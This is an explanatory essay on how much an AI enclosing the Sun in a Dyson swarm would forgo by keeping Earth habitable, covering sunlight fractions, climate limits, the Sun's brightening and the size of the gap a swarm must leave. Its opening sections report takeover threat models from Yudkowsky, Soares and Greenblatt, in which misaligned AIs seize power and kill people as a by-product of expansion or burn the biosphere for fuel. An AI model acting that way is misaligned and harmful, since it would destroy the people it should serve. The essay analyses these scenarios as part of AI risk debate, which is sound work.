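# What it would cost an AI harvesting the Sun to keep Earth habitable

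## The question and the quantities it needs

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and nearly all the rest escapes into space. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI expect that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, would one day put collectors around the Sun to use the light that now escapes. If the collectors took all of the Sun's light, Earth would freeze. To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to let some light through, keep the collectors' own heat off the planet and leave the planet's matter in place. It would lose a little by doing each of these. The size of the loss depends mostly on astronomy and engineering, but whether the AI would accept it depends on its goals.

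### The dispute

AI researchers have long known how small Earth's share is. In a keynote covered by TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that AIs will notice that most resources lie in space, not in Earth's thin film of life, and will expand accordingly. He did not promise that this would keep anyone safe, but effective accelerationists, a loose online movement that favours building AI as fast as possible, often argue that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone.

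Ryan Greenblatt makes a more guarded argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He agrees that AIs with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even an extremely weak motive might be enough. Still, he guesses that if misaligned AIs (AIs that work against their developers' intentions) took over, about half of the people now living would die, with about a one in four chance that everyone would.

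Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, accepts that Earth's share of sunlight is tiny but denies that this means a superintelligence would spare Earth. His 2024 thread became *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. *The Sun is big* compares sparing Earth to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77. Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and $77 is the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's share of sunlight, about one part in 2.2 billion. He will not send a stranger $77 merely because he would never miss it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be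 a negligible expense?* They note that keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house would also be a negligible expense, but you almost certainly don't do it.

Readers of the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, criticized the Arnault comparison. One objected that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, so a better match is a founder whose tiny company Arnault has seized, and who asks to keep drawing its old income of $77 a year. Another thought that Arnault turns strangers down because there are so many of them. That seems partly right, since $77 for each of eight billion people comes to over $600 billion, more than three times his fortune, whereas there is only one Earth. The reply was that humans are still only one of countless things an AI might spend $77 on. Other readers complained that Yudkowsky had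 picked a weak opponent and left out Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, two AI researchers who think a superintelligence might care about people a little. His defenders answered that he had only set out to refute the argument from size.

He does refute it. If an AI has no interest in people, any cost above zero is a reason to take the sunlight, whether it is a billionth or a trillionth. But the size of the cost matters to Greenblatt's argument, which weighs it against a motive that may also be tiny, so a few orders of magnitude either way could decide the outcome.

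### What a Dyson swarm is

The idea of enclosing the Sun goes back to science fiction; the physicist Freeman Dyson credited Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937). The first scientific treatment was Dyson's short 1960 report about aliens, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*. Dyson reasoned that matter and energy ultimately limit a technical species, and that a species in a solar system like ours could in principle access the mass of Jupiter and the Sun's entire output.

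He gave three estimates to show that this was not absurd. Industry growing at 1% a year would expand a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer two to three metres thick, enough to live in and hold the machinery. He expected that within a few thousand years an industrial species would live in "an artificial biosphere which completely surrounds its parent star", and he told astronomers to look for the infrared glow. He wrote that he was not arguing that this would happen in our own system.

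Dyson used the word "shell" in the report, and many readers pictured a solid ball. In a letter the same year, quoted in a review by the astronomer Jason Wright (2020), Dyson wrote that a solid shell or ring would be "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star". Some readers still misunderstood, and decades later, in an interview for Web of Stories, he still regretted the phrase "artificial biosphere".

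According to Wright, a solid shell would not stay centred on the Sun by itself. If it drifted to one side, the part closer to the Sun would feel a stronger pull, but there would be less of it, and for a perfect sphere the two effects cancel exactly. The force of sunlight on the inside cancels too. With nothing to bring the shell back to the centre, any small nudge would eventually carry it into the Sun unless engines kept correcting its position. FirstPrinciples describes an exception found by the engineer Colin McInnes, in which a rigid shell can be stable around one star of a pair, but the Sun is a single star. McInnes has also worked on what he calls a Dyson bubble, which is another constellation of separate discs, according to Centauri Dreams' *Stability of Interstellar Big Dumb Objects* (2026).

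A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate collectors that together catch much or all of a star's light. A collector may be a mirror, a solar panel or a heat engine. Wright applies the older term "Dyson sphere" to any such arrangement, whatever its shape. The builder can choose the swarm's distance from the Sun, which affects whether it shades Earth. Dyson's layer, at twice Earth's distance, would have been outside Earth's orbit and cast no shadow on the planet. A swarm closer to the Sun than Earth blocks Earth's sunlight unless its builder leaves an opening.

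Dyson expected such structures for the Malthusian reason that populations and industries grow until they reach a limit. The argument about AI doesn't depend on population growth. In his MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues that an AI has reason to enclose the whole Sun if even one part of its goals can always be served slightly better with slightly more energy. He adds that companies will not stop at an easygoing AI when a more tenacious one makes more money. People dispute this argument about motives. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, allows that AIs might not want rapid industrial expansion, but adds that if there are several, only one needs to want it, unless the others coordinate with it or fight it.

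It is easier to accept that such an AI would choose the Sun in particular. Seawater contains deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that is the usual candidate for fusion fuel, but fusing all of it would yield only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a day.

### The numbers, and how to read them

The mean distance from Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, is the astronomical unit (AU). A one-square-metre surface facing the Sun at that distance, above the atmosphere, receives about 1,361 watts, roughly the power of an electric heater. Astronomers call this figure the solar constant, although it varies by about 0.08%.

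These two numbers give the Sun's total power output, its luminosity. Imagine a sphere with the Sun at its centre and a radius of 1 AU. All the Sun's light passes through it, at 1,361 watts for every square metre. The area of a sphere is 4π times the square of its radius, so

luminosity = 4π × (1 AU)² × 1,361 W/m² ≈ 383,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 watts.

Such a long number is hard to read, so scientists write it as 3.83 × 10²⁶, which means 3.83 with the decimal point moved 26 places to the right. The International Astronomical Union, which sets standard units for astronomers, uses the rounded value 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts in its Resolution B3 (2015).

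A minus sign in the exponent moves the decimal point to the left, so 10⁻⁹ is a billionth and 10⁻¹² a trillionth. Earth's share of the Sun's output, the intercepted fraction, is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.00000000045. Dividing 1 by this number gives "one part in 2.2 billion". Zeros are easy to miscount in the long form. The If Anyone Builds It supplement correctly gives the share as one part in 2.2 billion, but the same sentence also gives it as 0.0000045 percent, which is a hundred times too much. Multiplying two numbers in the short form means multiplying the front parts and adding the exponents, so 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, the sunlight that reaches Earth.

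The fractions 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹² differ by a factor of a thousand, though they look similar on the page. Expressing such fractions as shares of Arnault's $170 billion makes the differences easier to grasp.

| Share | One part in | Of $170 billion | Something of about this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | a thousand | $170 million | Arnault's charitable giving as a share of his wealth, on one LessWrong reader's estimate |
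| 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 | $510,000 | Earth's mass as a share of the Sun's mass |
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.2 billion | $77 | Earth's sunlight as a share of the Sun's output |
| 10⁻¹² | a trillion | 17 cents | Greenblatt's rough figure for keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their brains), as a share of all the resources AIs could ever reach |
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 480 trillion | 0.04 cents | The bodily power of eight billion people as a share of the Sun's output |

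The last row comes from a figure that both the MIRI essay and the supplement use. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. That is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth, so the amount of sunlight needed to spare people depends heavily on whether that means sustaining only their bodies or the planet with its oceans and forests.

The IAU's best estimate of the Sun's luminosity has an uncertainty of 1.4 × 10²³ watts, about 800,000 times the sunlight that Earth receives. An AI that left Earth its sunlight would give up an amount of power far smaller than that uncertainty, but it would still give it up, which is Yudkowsky's point.

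### Energy, matter and time

An AI that spared Earth would forgo the energy in the sunlight it let through, plus whatever efficiency its collectors lost by sending their heat away from Earth. The usual figure of one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output covers only the sunlight. Soares and Yudkowsky note in the supplement that a gap that follows Earth around its orbit is physically possible but awkward to arrange, and that infrared from the collectors would overheat the planet unless it were aimed carefully.

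The AI would also forgo Earth's matter, several trillion trillion kilograms of rock and metal that it could turn into collectors, computers or probes. Living things are also fuel. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) gives an estimate, which he says is from memory, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area.

Keeping Earth habitable might also delay the AI. It would start out on Earth, using the planet's factories and relying on its oceans to carry away heat, so sparing the planet could slow the early stages. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so a delay would leave fewer for the AI to reach. Greenblatt thinks this delay would be the largest loss, though he expects it to be under a month.

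These costs convert into one another at rates that change as the AI grows. Burning the biosphere, as in Soares's example, would release as much energy as ten days of sunlight over the entire Earth, which the whole Sun gives off in under half a millisecond. An AI with a finished swarm would gain almost nothing from that, but the same fuel might speed up an AI that has not yet left the ground, which is the use Soares has in mind. Leaving Earth its sunlight, by contrast, takes nothing from the AI until the swarm is nearly complete, when the AI is already very rich.

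### A fraction of what?

"A billionth" means nothing until one knows what it is a billionth of, and people in this dispute use several different totals.

The usual total for energy is the Sun's present output, and keeping Earth lit would take 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it for as long as the Sun shines and the swarm works. For matter, the natural total is the solar system, but Earth's share depends greatly on which parts of it count. By the IAU's constants, Earth has 1/318 of the mass of Jupiter, the planet Dyson proposed to use, and 1/333,000 of the mass of the Sun. Earth would therefore be about a thousand times larger a share of the available matter for an AI that could mine only planets than for one that could mine the Sun.

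An AI that mined the Sun, a process called star lifting, and fused the matter in its own power plants could get far more energy than the Sun will ever release by shining. Earth's light would be an even smaller fraction of this larger total, provided the AI could light Earth some other way. If keeping Earth habitable required leaving the Sun alone, the AI would give up nearly all of that energy.

Another quantity is the reachable universe, all the galaxies that a probe leaving now could still reach. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On Eating the Sun* says that leaving the Sun intact would throw away orders of magnitude more resources than anyone ever has. The commenter is addressing the objection that the Sun is a small percentage of the cosmos, which can also be true.

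Yudkowsky's 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and Greenblatt's "less than one billionth" measure different things. Yudkowsky divides Earth's sunlight by the Sun's output. Greenblatt divides a loss that comes mostly from delay by everything that AIs from Earth could ever reach, including the stars of a great many galaxies. Earth's sunlight would be a far smaller fraction of that total than of the Sun's output, and Yudkowsky's fraction does not include the loss from a month's delay.

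## How much sunlight Earth receives and how much it needs

Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the fraction of the Sun's light that hits Earth. At Earth's distance, the Sun's light is spread evenly over a sphere with a radius of 1 AU. Earth blocks a disc of that light, so its share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere.

### The light Earth intercepts

Call Earth's radius R and its distance from the Sun d. The disc has an area of πR² and the sphere has an area of 4πd². The π cancels, which leaves

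intercepted fraction = πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d².

Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. This fraction is the area of Earth's disc, πR², divided by the area of a sphere with a radius equal to Earth's distance from the Sun, 4πd², which simplifies to (R/d)²/4. Earth's mean radius R is 6,371 km and its mean distance d from the Sun is 149.6 million km, so R/d is 0.0000426.

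That share of the Sun's output is the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reaches Earth. You can get the same figure without knowing the distance to the Sun by multiplying the area of Earth's disc, about 128 trillion square metres, by the 1,361 watts that each square metre receives. The two methods must agree because the Sun's output is itself calculated from the 1,361 watts. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts from all sources, so Earth receives between eight and nine thousand times as much power as people use.

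Yudkowsky got his more exact figure, 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, from OpenAI's GPT-o1 and checked only its order of magnitude himself. The figure is right, and you get it by using Earth's equatorial radius, 6,378 km, instead of the mean radius.

Two other details matter slightly more, though each changes the answer by less than 10%. Earth's orbit is a little oval, so the planet gets about 7% more light in early January than in early July, but the yearly average stays very close to the solar constant. The atmosphere also intercepts light, and counting its lowest 100 km as part of Earth's disc would add about 3%. The swarm could lose more than this if its gap also let out light that misses Earth.

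### What "habitable" could mean

The AI would have to give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output to leave Earth's sunlight unchanged. It could give up far less if it aimed to keep only some of Earth's life alive.

With full sunlight, the oceans stay liquid, rain falls, and forests and plankton grow without anyone managing them. Earth reflects about 30% of the light back into space, mostly off clouds. The AI couldn't avoid this loss by sending 30% less, because Earth would then reflect about 30% of the smaller amount.

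The AI might instead let through only the wavelengths that plants use, from about 400 to 700 nanometres, and keep the ultraviolet and infrared. This band is roughly the light people can see, and it carries a little under half of the energy in sunlight. If its share is 45%, Earth would need about 8 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Plants would have enough light, but the planet would lose more than half of its heating and freeze over unless warmth came from somewhere else, perhaps from the infrared that the collectors must give off as waste heat. The AI would save only a little over half of the sunlight Earth receives, which is already a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

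The AI would save much more if it stopped keeping the outdoors habitable. People could live in sealed, heated buildings and grow food under electric lamps. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, or about 2,000 kilocalories a day. A lamp-lit farm might turn 1% or 2% of its electricity into food, since lamps waste some of the power as heat, plants store only a few per cent of the light, and much of what they store goes into stalks and roots. Each person's food would therefore take roughly 5 to 10 kilowatts, though better lamps or crops would lower this. Eight billion people would need between 40 and 80 trillion watts, which is two to four times what humanity uses now and 1 to 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. Everything else that people now use energy for takes about 2.5 kilowatts each, which would add between a quarter and a half to the total.

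Yudkowsky and the If Anyone Builds It supplement count even less, the 800 gigawatts that human bodies burn. That is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output and about a quarter of the electricity the world generates. It is much too low an estimate of the power needed to feed everyone, because it assumes that every watt becomes food. Lamp-lit farms would need 50 to 100 times as much. A superintelligence might make food directly from electricity, water and air more efficiently than a plant can, so the power it needs could fall somewhere in between. But it would need at least 800 gigawatts as long as people had bodies like today's.

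| What the AI keeps going | Power (watts) | Share of the Sun's output | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole planet in today's sunlight | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Earth gets all its present light, including the 30% it reflects |
| Plants, on the wavelengths they use | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | These wavelengths carry 45% of the energy; warmth comes from another source |
| People, on food grown under lamps | 4 to 8 × 10¹³ | 1 to 2 × 10⁻¹³ | Eight billion people at 5 to 10 kilowatts each, for food alone |
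| People's bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Eight billion people at 100 watts each; all the power becomes food |

Feeding everyone from lamp-lit farms takes 2,000 to 4,000 times less power than leaving Earth its full sunlight, because sunlight falls on oceans, deserts and ice caps as well as on fields. If full sunlight costs Arnault $77, the farms cost him 2 to 4 cents. Most of what Earth gets from the Sun is warmth, spread over 510 million square kilometres, so full sunlight takes the same amount of power whether eight thousand or eight billion people live here.

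Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system is irrelevant. The 800 gigawatts are a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone, so an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do it using only Earth's resources. The supplement adds that wanting this a little may not be enough, since the AI would have to prefer living people to every other use of the 800 gigawatts.

The low-energy options are also a problem for anyone who hopes, as Greenblatt does, that a very weak motive might be enough. An AI with only a faint preference for human survival might satisfy it by keeping people alive indoors on a frozen planet.

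### How much brighter or dimmer Earth's light could be

If the AI chose to keep Earth habitable with sunlight, it would have to supply about the right amount. A planet's temperature settles where the heat it gives off equals the heat it absorbs. Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc it presents to the Sun, so the 1,361 watts reaching each square metre of the disc average out to about 340 watts per square metre of surface. Earth reflects about 100 of those and absorbs the other 240, so it has to radiate 240 back to space as infrared.

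Earth's temperature is sensitive to small changes in sunlight. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) used a three-dimensional climate model, which simulates winds, clouds and rain around the globe. With carbon dioxide at 400 parts per million, close to today's level, and 4.4% more sunlight, the average surface temperature rose from 15 °C to 23 °C. That is nearly 2 °C for each extra 1% of sunlight, and most of the simpler models in the comparison warmed more. The last ice age was about 5 or 6 °C colder than the nineteenth century, so if dimming works about as strongly as brightening, 3% less sunlight might be enough to cause another. An AI that wanted to keep today's farms and forests would probably have to hold sunlight steady to within about 1%. That 1% is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹² of the Sun's output, so the difficulty would be in controlling the swarm, not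 in supplying the energy.

Much larger changes in sunlight would destroy the climate altogether. Too much sunlight could cause a runaway greenhouse. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps infrared. If a planet gets hot enough, its air holds so much vapour that infrared from the ground can't escape, and only the upper part of the weather layer still radiates to space. That part stays at about the same temperature however hot the ground gets, which limits how fast the planet can lose heat. If the planet absorbs heat faster than this limit, it keeps heating until its oceans have evaporated and its surface glows. *Inner Edge Habitable Zone Limits Around Main Sequence Stars* (Windsor, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the planet comes back into balance at about 1,400 kelvin, or 1,100 °C.

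Researchers roughly agree on the ceiling. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) uses 282 watts per square metre. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) attributes the same figure to Goldblatt and colleagues (2013) and gives a published range of 280 to 310. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) reports a later, slightly lower estimate of 276 by Selsis and colleagues. The ceiling is about a sixth above Earth's 240 watts, but the real margin is smaller because a warmer Earth absorbs more of its sunlight. Melting ice exposes darker ground and water, and the extra water vapour absorbs some of the Sun's infrared.

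The amount of sunlight that would push Earth over the ceiling is less certain. In 1993 Kasting and colleagues put the limit at 1.41 times today's sunlight. Kopparapu, Ramirez and colleagues (2013), in *Habitable Zones Around Main-Sequence Stars*, repeated the calculation with better data on how water vapour absorbs light and got only 1.06, although Windsor and colleagues quote the study's limit as 1.107. Both calculations treat the planet as a single cloudless column of air saturated with water vapour. One model in *Abrupt climate transition of icy worlds from snowball to moist or runaway* (2018) puts the limit at a solar constant of about 1,340 watts per square metre, slightly less than Earth gets now, but it assumes a column of pure steam, unlike Earth's air.

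Using a three-dimensional model, Leconte and colleagues found a limit of 375 watts of sunlight per square metre of surface, 10% more than today's 341. Air that rises in the tropics loses its water as rain and comes down dry over the subtropics, where more infrared can escape than the ceiling for saturated air allows. Just below the limit, the oceans in their model were still fairly mild but some land surfaces reached around 100 °C, so a stable climate can still be useless to people. Wolf and Toon used a different three-dimensional model, in which Earth stayed stable up to 1.21 times today's sunlight.

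Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from clouds, which cool a planet by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat. Windsor and colleagues gave a single-column model patchy clouds and found that an Earth-sized planet could orbit up to 3.3 times closer to its star than cloud-free estimates allow, depending on how the clouds behave. In Leconte and colleagues' model, by contrast, clouds formed higher up as Earth warmed, and there they trapped more heat than they reflected. *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (Chaverot and colleagues, 2023) models a planet covered in water and notes that the threshold depends on how a simulation is set up. A limit about 10% above today's sunlight seems a reasonable central guess, but an AI that cared about Earth would have good reason to stay well below it.

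A planet can also lose its oceans more slowly. If enough vapour reaches the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, sunlight splits the water and the hydrogen escapes to space. Kopparapu and colleagues estimated that this process, called a moist greenhouse, would start at only 1.015 times today's light, which would put Earth very close to the threshold already. Three-dimensional models suggest a wider margin. In Leconte and colleagues' runs, the stratosphere stayed too cold and dry for much water to escape, and Wolf and Toon found significant loss only at about 1.19 times today's light. Even then, losing the oceans would take billions of years.

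These limits apply to total heat, whatever its source. In *The Runaway Greenhouse*, Goldblatt and Watson (2012) attribute a runaway to an increase in external heating. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* covers planets that would be habitable with starlight alone but cross the limit when their star also heats them through tides. Infrared from a swarm would likewise bring Earth closer to these limits.

If Earth receives too little sunlight, it could freeze over. Ice reflects far more sunlight than open water, so a cooling planet grows more ice, which cools it further. Once the ice gets close enough to the tropics, it spreads all the way to the equator. Feulner, Bukenberger and Petri simulated a planet without continents in *Tracing the Snowball bifurcation of aquaplanets through time reveals a fundamental shift* (2023). With pre-industrial levels of carbon dioxide, it froze at about 91% of today's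 sunlight. They cite more detailed models of the real Earth, in which it freezes at between 89.5% and 94%. Another model, in *Thermodynamic Analysis of Snowball Earth Hysteresis Experiment* (2009), froze at a solar constant of 1,263 watts per square meter, about 93% of today's. These results are much closer together than the ones for the runaway greenhouse.

As with too much sunlight, too little would make life very hard well before the limit. In Feulner and colleagues' simulations with a Sun nearly as bright as today's, the coldest climates that kept any open water had an average temperature of about −15 °C, with ice covering half the ocean and reaching about the latitude of Cairo and New Orleans.

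Freezing over is also hard to undo. The 2009 analysis found two separate families of climates, one warm and one frozen, and Earth could be in either under today's sunlight. If the AI let the planet freeze and then restored the old light, the planet would stay frozen because the ice would keep reflecting the light away. Short dips in sunlight would be less dangerous. In some of Feulner and colleagues' runs for a younger, dimmer Sun, the ocean stayed half-frozen for between 70 and about 400 years before freezing over completely. Those times apply to climates just past the threshold. With no sunlight at all, the land would freeze within weeks.

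Earth's history seems to contradict these limits. According to *Astrophysical Conditions for Planetary Habitability* (2014), the Sun started its long stable life at about 70% of its present brightness. Between 4 and 2.5 billion years ago it was 20% to 25% dimmer than now, yet rocks from that time show that Earth had liquid water. Astronomers call this the faint young Sun paradox. The usual explanation is that the air held much more greenhouse gas. With 76% of today's sunlight, the level 3.6 billion years ago, Feulner and colleagues' simulated planet needed about 78,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide to stay unfrozen. At 83%, it needed about 10,000.

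An AI could also add carbon dioxide to the air to keep Earth warm with less sunlight, but it would gain little. Air with 78,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide would kill people, and 10,000 is unhealthy to breathe for long. Even at 10,000, the AI could reduce Earth's share of the Sun's output only from 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the planet would be on the brink of freezing. As long as sunlight keeps Earth warm, the AI would have to leave Earth close to the full amount it receives now.

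### The brightening Sun

The Sun itself will not hold Earth's light steady. As hydrogen in its core fuses into helium, the core becomes denser, which speeds up the fusion. Haqq-Misra and Wolf use a standard formula for the result, in which t is the time from now in billions of years:

sunlight compared with today = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.38 × t ÷ 4.55).

The formula gives a Sun 1.008 times as bright as today's in a hundred million years and 1.09 times as bright in a billion years. The second figure is close to the 10% increase in Schröder and Connon Smith (2008), *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*. For the Sun's birth, the formula gives 0.72 times today's brightness, which is consistent with the view that the young Sun was fainter.

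Earth has a slow thermostat that may offset part of this. Rain washes carbon dioxide out of the air, the dissolved gas reacts with rock, and the carbon ends up in limestone on the seabed until volcanoes release it again. In a warmer climate the reaction speeds up and removes more carbon dioxide, which cools the planet over about half a million years. If the thermostat works well, the temperature stays the same but plants gradually run out of carbon dioxide, and if it works badly, plants keep their carbon dioxide but overheat. Haqq-Misra and Wolf simulated both extremes. The table's last column is the share of the Sun's output that would keep Earth's sunlight at today's level.

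| Years from now | Sunlight compared with today | Temperature if carbon dioxide stays at 400 parts per million | Carbon dioxide that keeps Earth at about 15 °C (parts per million) | Share needed to keep today's sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 15 °C | 400 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 500 million | 1.044 | 23 °C | 135 | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 billion | 1.091 | 28 °C | 34 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1.5 billion | 1.143 | 36 °C | 6 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
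| 2 billion | 1.20 | 75 °C | 0.45 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Most earlier estimates had plants dying out within a billion years. In 1982 Lovelock and Whitfield gave them only 100 million years, because they assumed that nearly all vegetation would die once carbon dioxide fell to 150 parts per million. Ten years later Caldeira and Kasting extended the estimate to about 900 million years, because some plants, including maize and many grasses, can survive at 10 parts per million. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argue that rock weathering, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, responds only weakly to temperature, so land plants would last 1.6 to 1.86 billion years and then die of heat. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) examined whether reactions on the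 seabed and irregular volcanic activity would shorten that time. It found that a lifespan of more than about a billion years is very likely and that 1.86 billion remains plausible.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf estimate that land plants will die out in 1.35 to 1.87 billion years. The early date assumes that plants starve when carbon dioxide falls to 10 parts per million, and the late one assumes that the hardiest land plants survive up to 65 °C. But if Leconte and colleagues are right about the runaway greenhouse, the oceans would start to boil away before then, in about 1.1 billion years. The later estimate for the runaway, about 2.2 billion years, comes from Wolf and Toon's runs on an earlier version of the model that Haqq-Misra and Wolf use. They ask for checks with other three-dimensional models. Until someone does them, it is sensible to assume that Earth would need shade within a billion years,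 though it might manage without it for nearly twice as long.

The shade would have to block about 8% of the light a billion years from now and 17% after two billion. That would be an enormous project for a civilisation without a swarm, and *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), which puts the end of Earth's natural habitability about a billion years away, lists the brightening among several threats that would each need engineering on a huge scale. An AI with a finished swarm would need only a minor adjustment. As the Sun brightened, the collectors would take a slightly larger share of its light, and Earth's share would fall from 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ now to 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ in two billion years. Keeping Earth's sunlight steady would also prevent the brightening from speeding up the loss of carbon dioxide from the air.

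If the AI kept Earth's light at today's level, the planet could stay habitable for longer than it would without a swarm. Its volcanoes will still eventually die down, which would cut off the supply of carbon dioxide, and in about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and probably swallow Earth, unless someone moves the planet first.

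## The gap a swarm must leave for Earth

In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines a Dyson shell with a hole that lets sunlight through to Earth. He estimates that the AI would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, the fraction that falls on Earth. This is correct only if all the light that leaves through the hole lands on Earth. One reader who checked his calculation noted, without pursuing the point, that the Sun is "not nearly a point". Light from different parts of the Sun passes through the hole at different angles, so most of it misses Earth. If the collectors are at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the hole has to let out about 30,000 times as much light as Earth receives.

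### Why the gap is wider than Earth

The Sun's radius is 695,700 km, or 109 times Earth's. Every part of the Sun's face sends some light to Earth, so the rays that reach us start out as a bundle as wide as the Sun and narrow steadily to the width of Earth. Call the swarm's distance from the Sun r and Earth's distance d. Where the bundle passes through the swarm, its radius is

radius of the gap = (1 − r/d) × Sun's radius + (r/d) × Earth's radius.

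Mercury's average distance from the Sun is 0.387 AU, so r/d is 0.387. The Sun's part of the sum is 0.613 × 695,700 km, about 426,500 km, and Earth's part is 0.387 × 6,371 km, about 2,500 km. The gap must have a radius of about 429,000 km, which is more than the distance from Earth to the Moon.

The share of the Sun's output that leaves through the gap is the gap's area divided by the area of the whole sphere, or the square of the gap's radius divided by 4r², where r is the sphere's radius. For a swarm at Mercury's distance, this is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one part in 73,000. Only about one part in 30,000 of the light that gets out hits Earth.

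If the Sun were a point, a hole with a radius of 2,500 km would be enough. With the real Sun, someone on Earth looking up through a hole that size would see only about one part in 30,000 of the Sun's face. Noon would be about as bright as a night with a dozen full Moons, and the oceans would freeze. The AI couldn't save much by trimming the correct gap either. Each part of it lets through light from a different patch of the Sun's face, so closing a tenth of the gap would cost Earth about a tenth of its sunlight. (The rim is a slight exception, because the Sun looks a little dimmer towards its edge.)

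| Swarm's distance from the Sun | Radius of the gap | Share of the Sun's output leaving through it | Compared with the light that hits Earth | Of Arnault's $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 AU | 627,000 km | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 970,000 times | $75 million |
| 0.387 AU (Mercury) | 429,000 km | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 30,000 times | $2.3 million |
| 0.72 AU (Venus) | 199,000 km | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,900 times | $146,000 |
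| 0.99 AU | 13,300 km | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.4 times | $340 |

The AI could shrink the gap by building farther out, but it would need more collectors. A sphere at 0.99 AU has 6.5 times the area of one at Mercury's distance. Building the extra collectors to save 0.0014% of the Sun's output would make little sense, especially since there are easier ways to save most of that 0.0014%.

These losses are also measured against a swarm that would otherwise catch all the Sun's light, which would be hard to build. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), collectors would need ever more elaborate manoeuvres to stay out of one another's shadows as their number grew, and catching all the light may be impossible. If the collectors followed random orbits, avoiding collisions but not shadows, the average number in the path of a ray would be their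 total area divided by the area of the sphere. A swarm with just enough area to cover the sphere once would then miss 37% of the light, and it would need about 11 times that area to make its accidental leaks as small as the gap at Mercury's distance. The gap would therefore hardly add to the losses of a randomly arranged swarm.

Earth would need the gap even early in construction. Randomly arranged collectors covering 1% of the sphere would dim Earth's sunlight by about 1%, roughly the most that today's farms and forests could withstand. Earth would freeze over in the climate models at a coverage between 6% and 11%.

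### A moving gap or an empty band

Dawn Drescher estimated the size of the gap for a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun in *Welfare Biology and AI* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In one design, the gap follows Earth around the Sun, and any collector about to enter it moves aside. Drescher puts this gap at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere. In the other, the AI leaves a permanent band empty all the way around the Sun, in the plane of Earth's orbit, so that no collector has to move aside. Drescher puts the band at 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, because it has to cover every direction in which Earth will lie during the year.

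Both figures are calculated as if the Sun were a point. The post makes the band as wide as Earth appears from the Sun, about 0.005°. At Mercury's distance, the bundle of sunlight that reaches Earth is 174 times wider than that. The area of the moving gap grows with the square of its width, so the gap becomes 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere.

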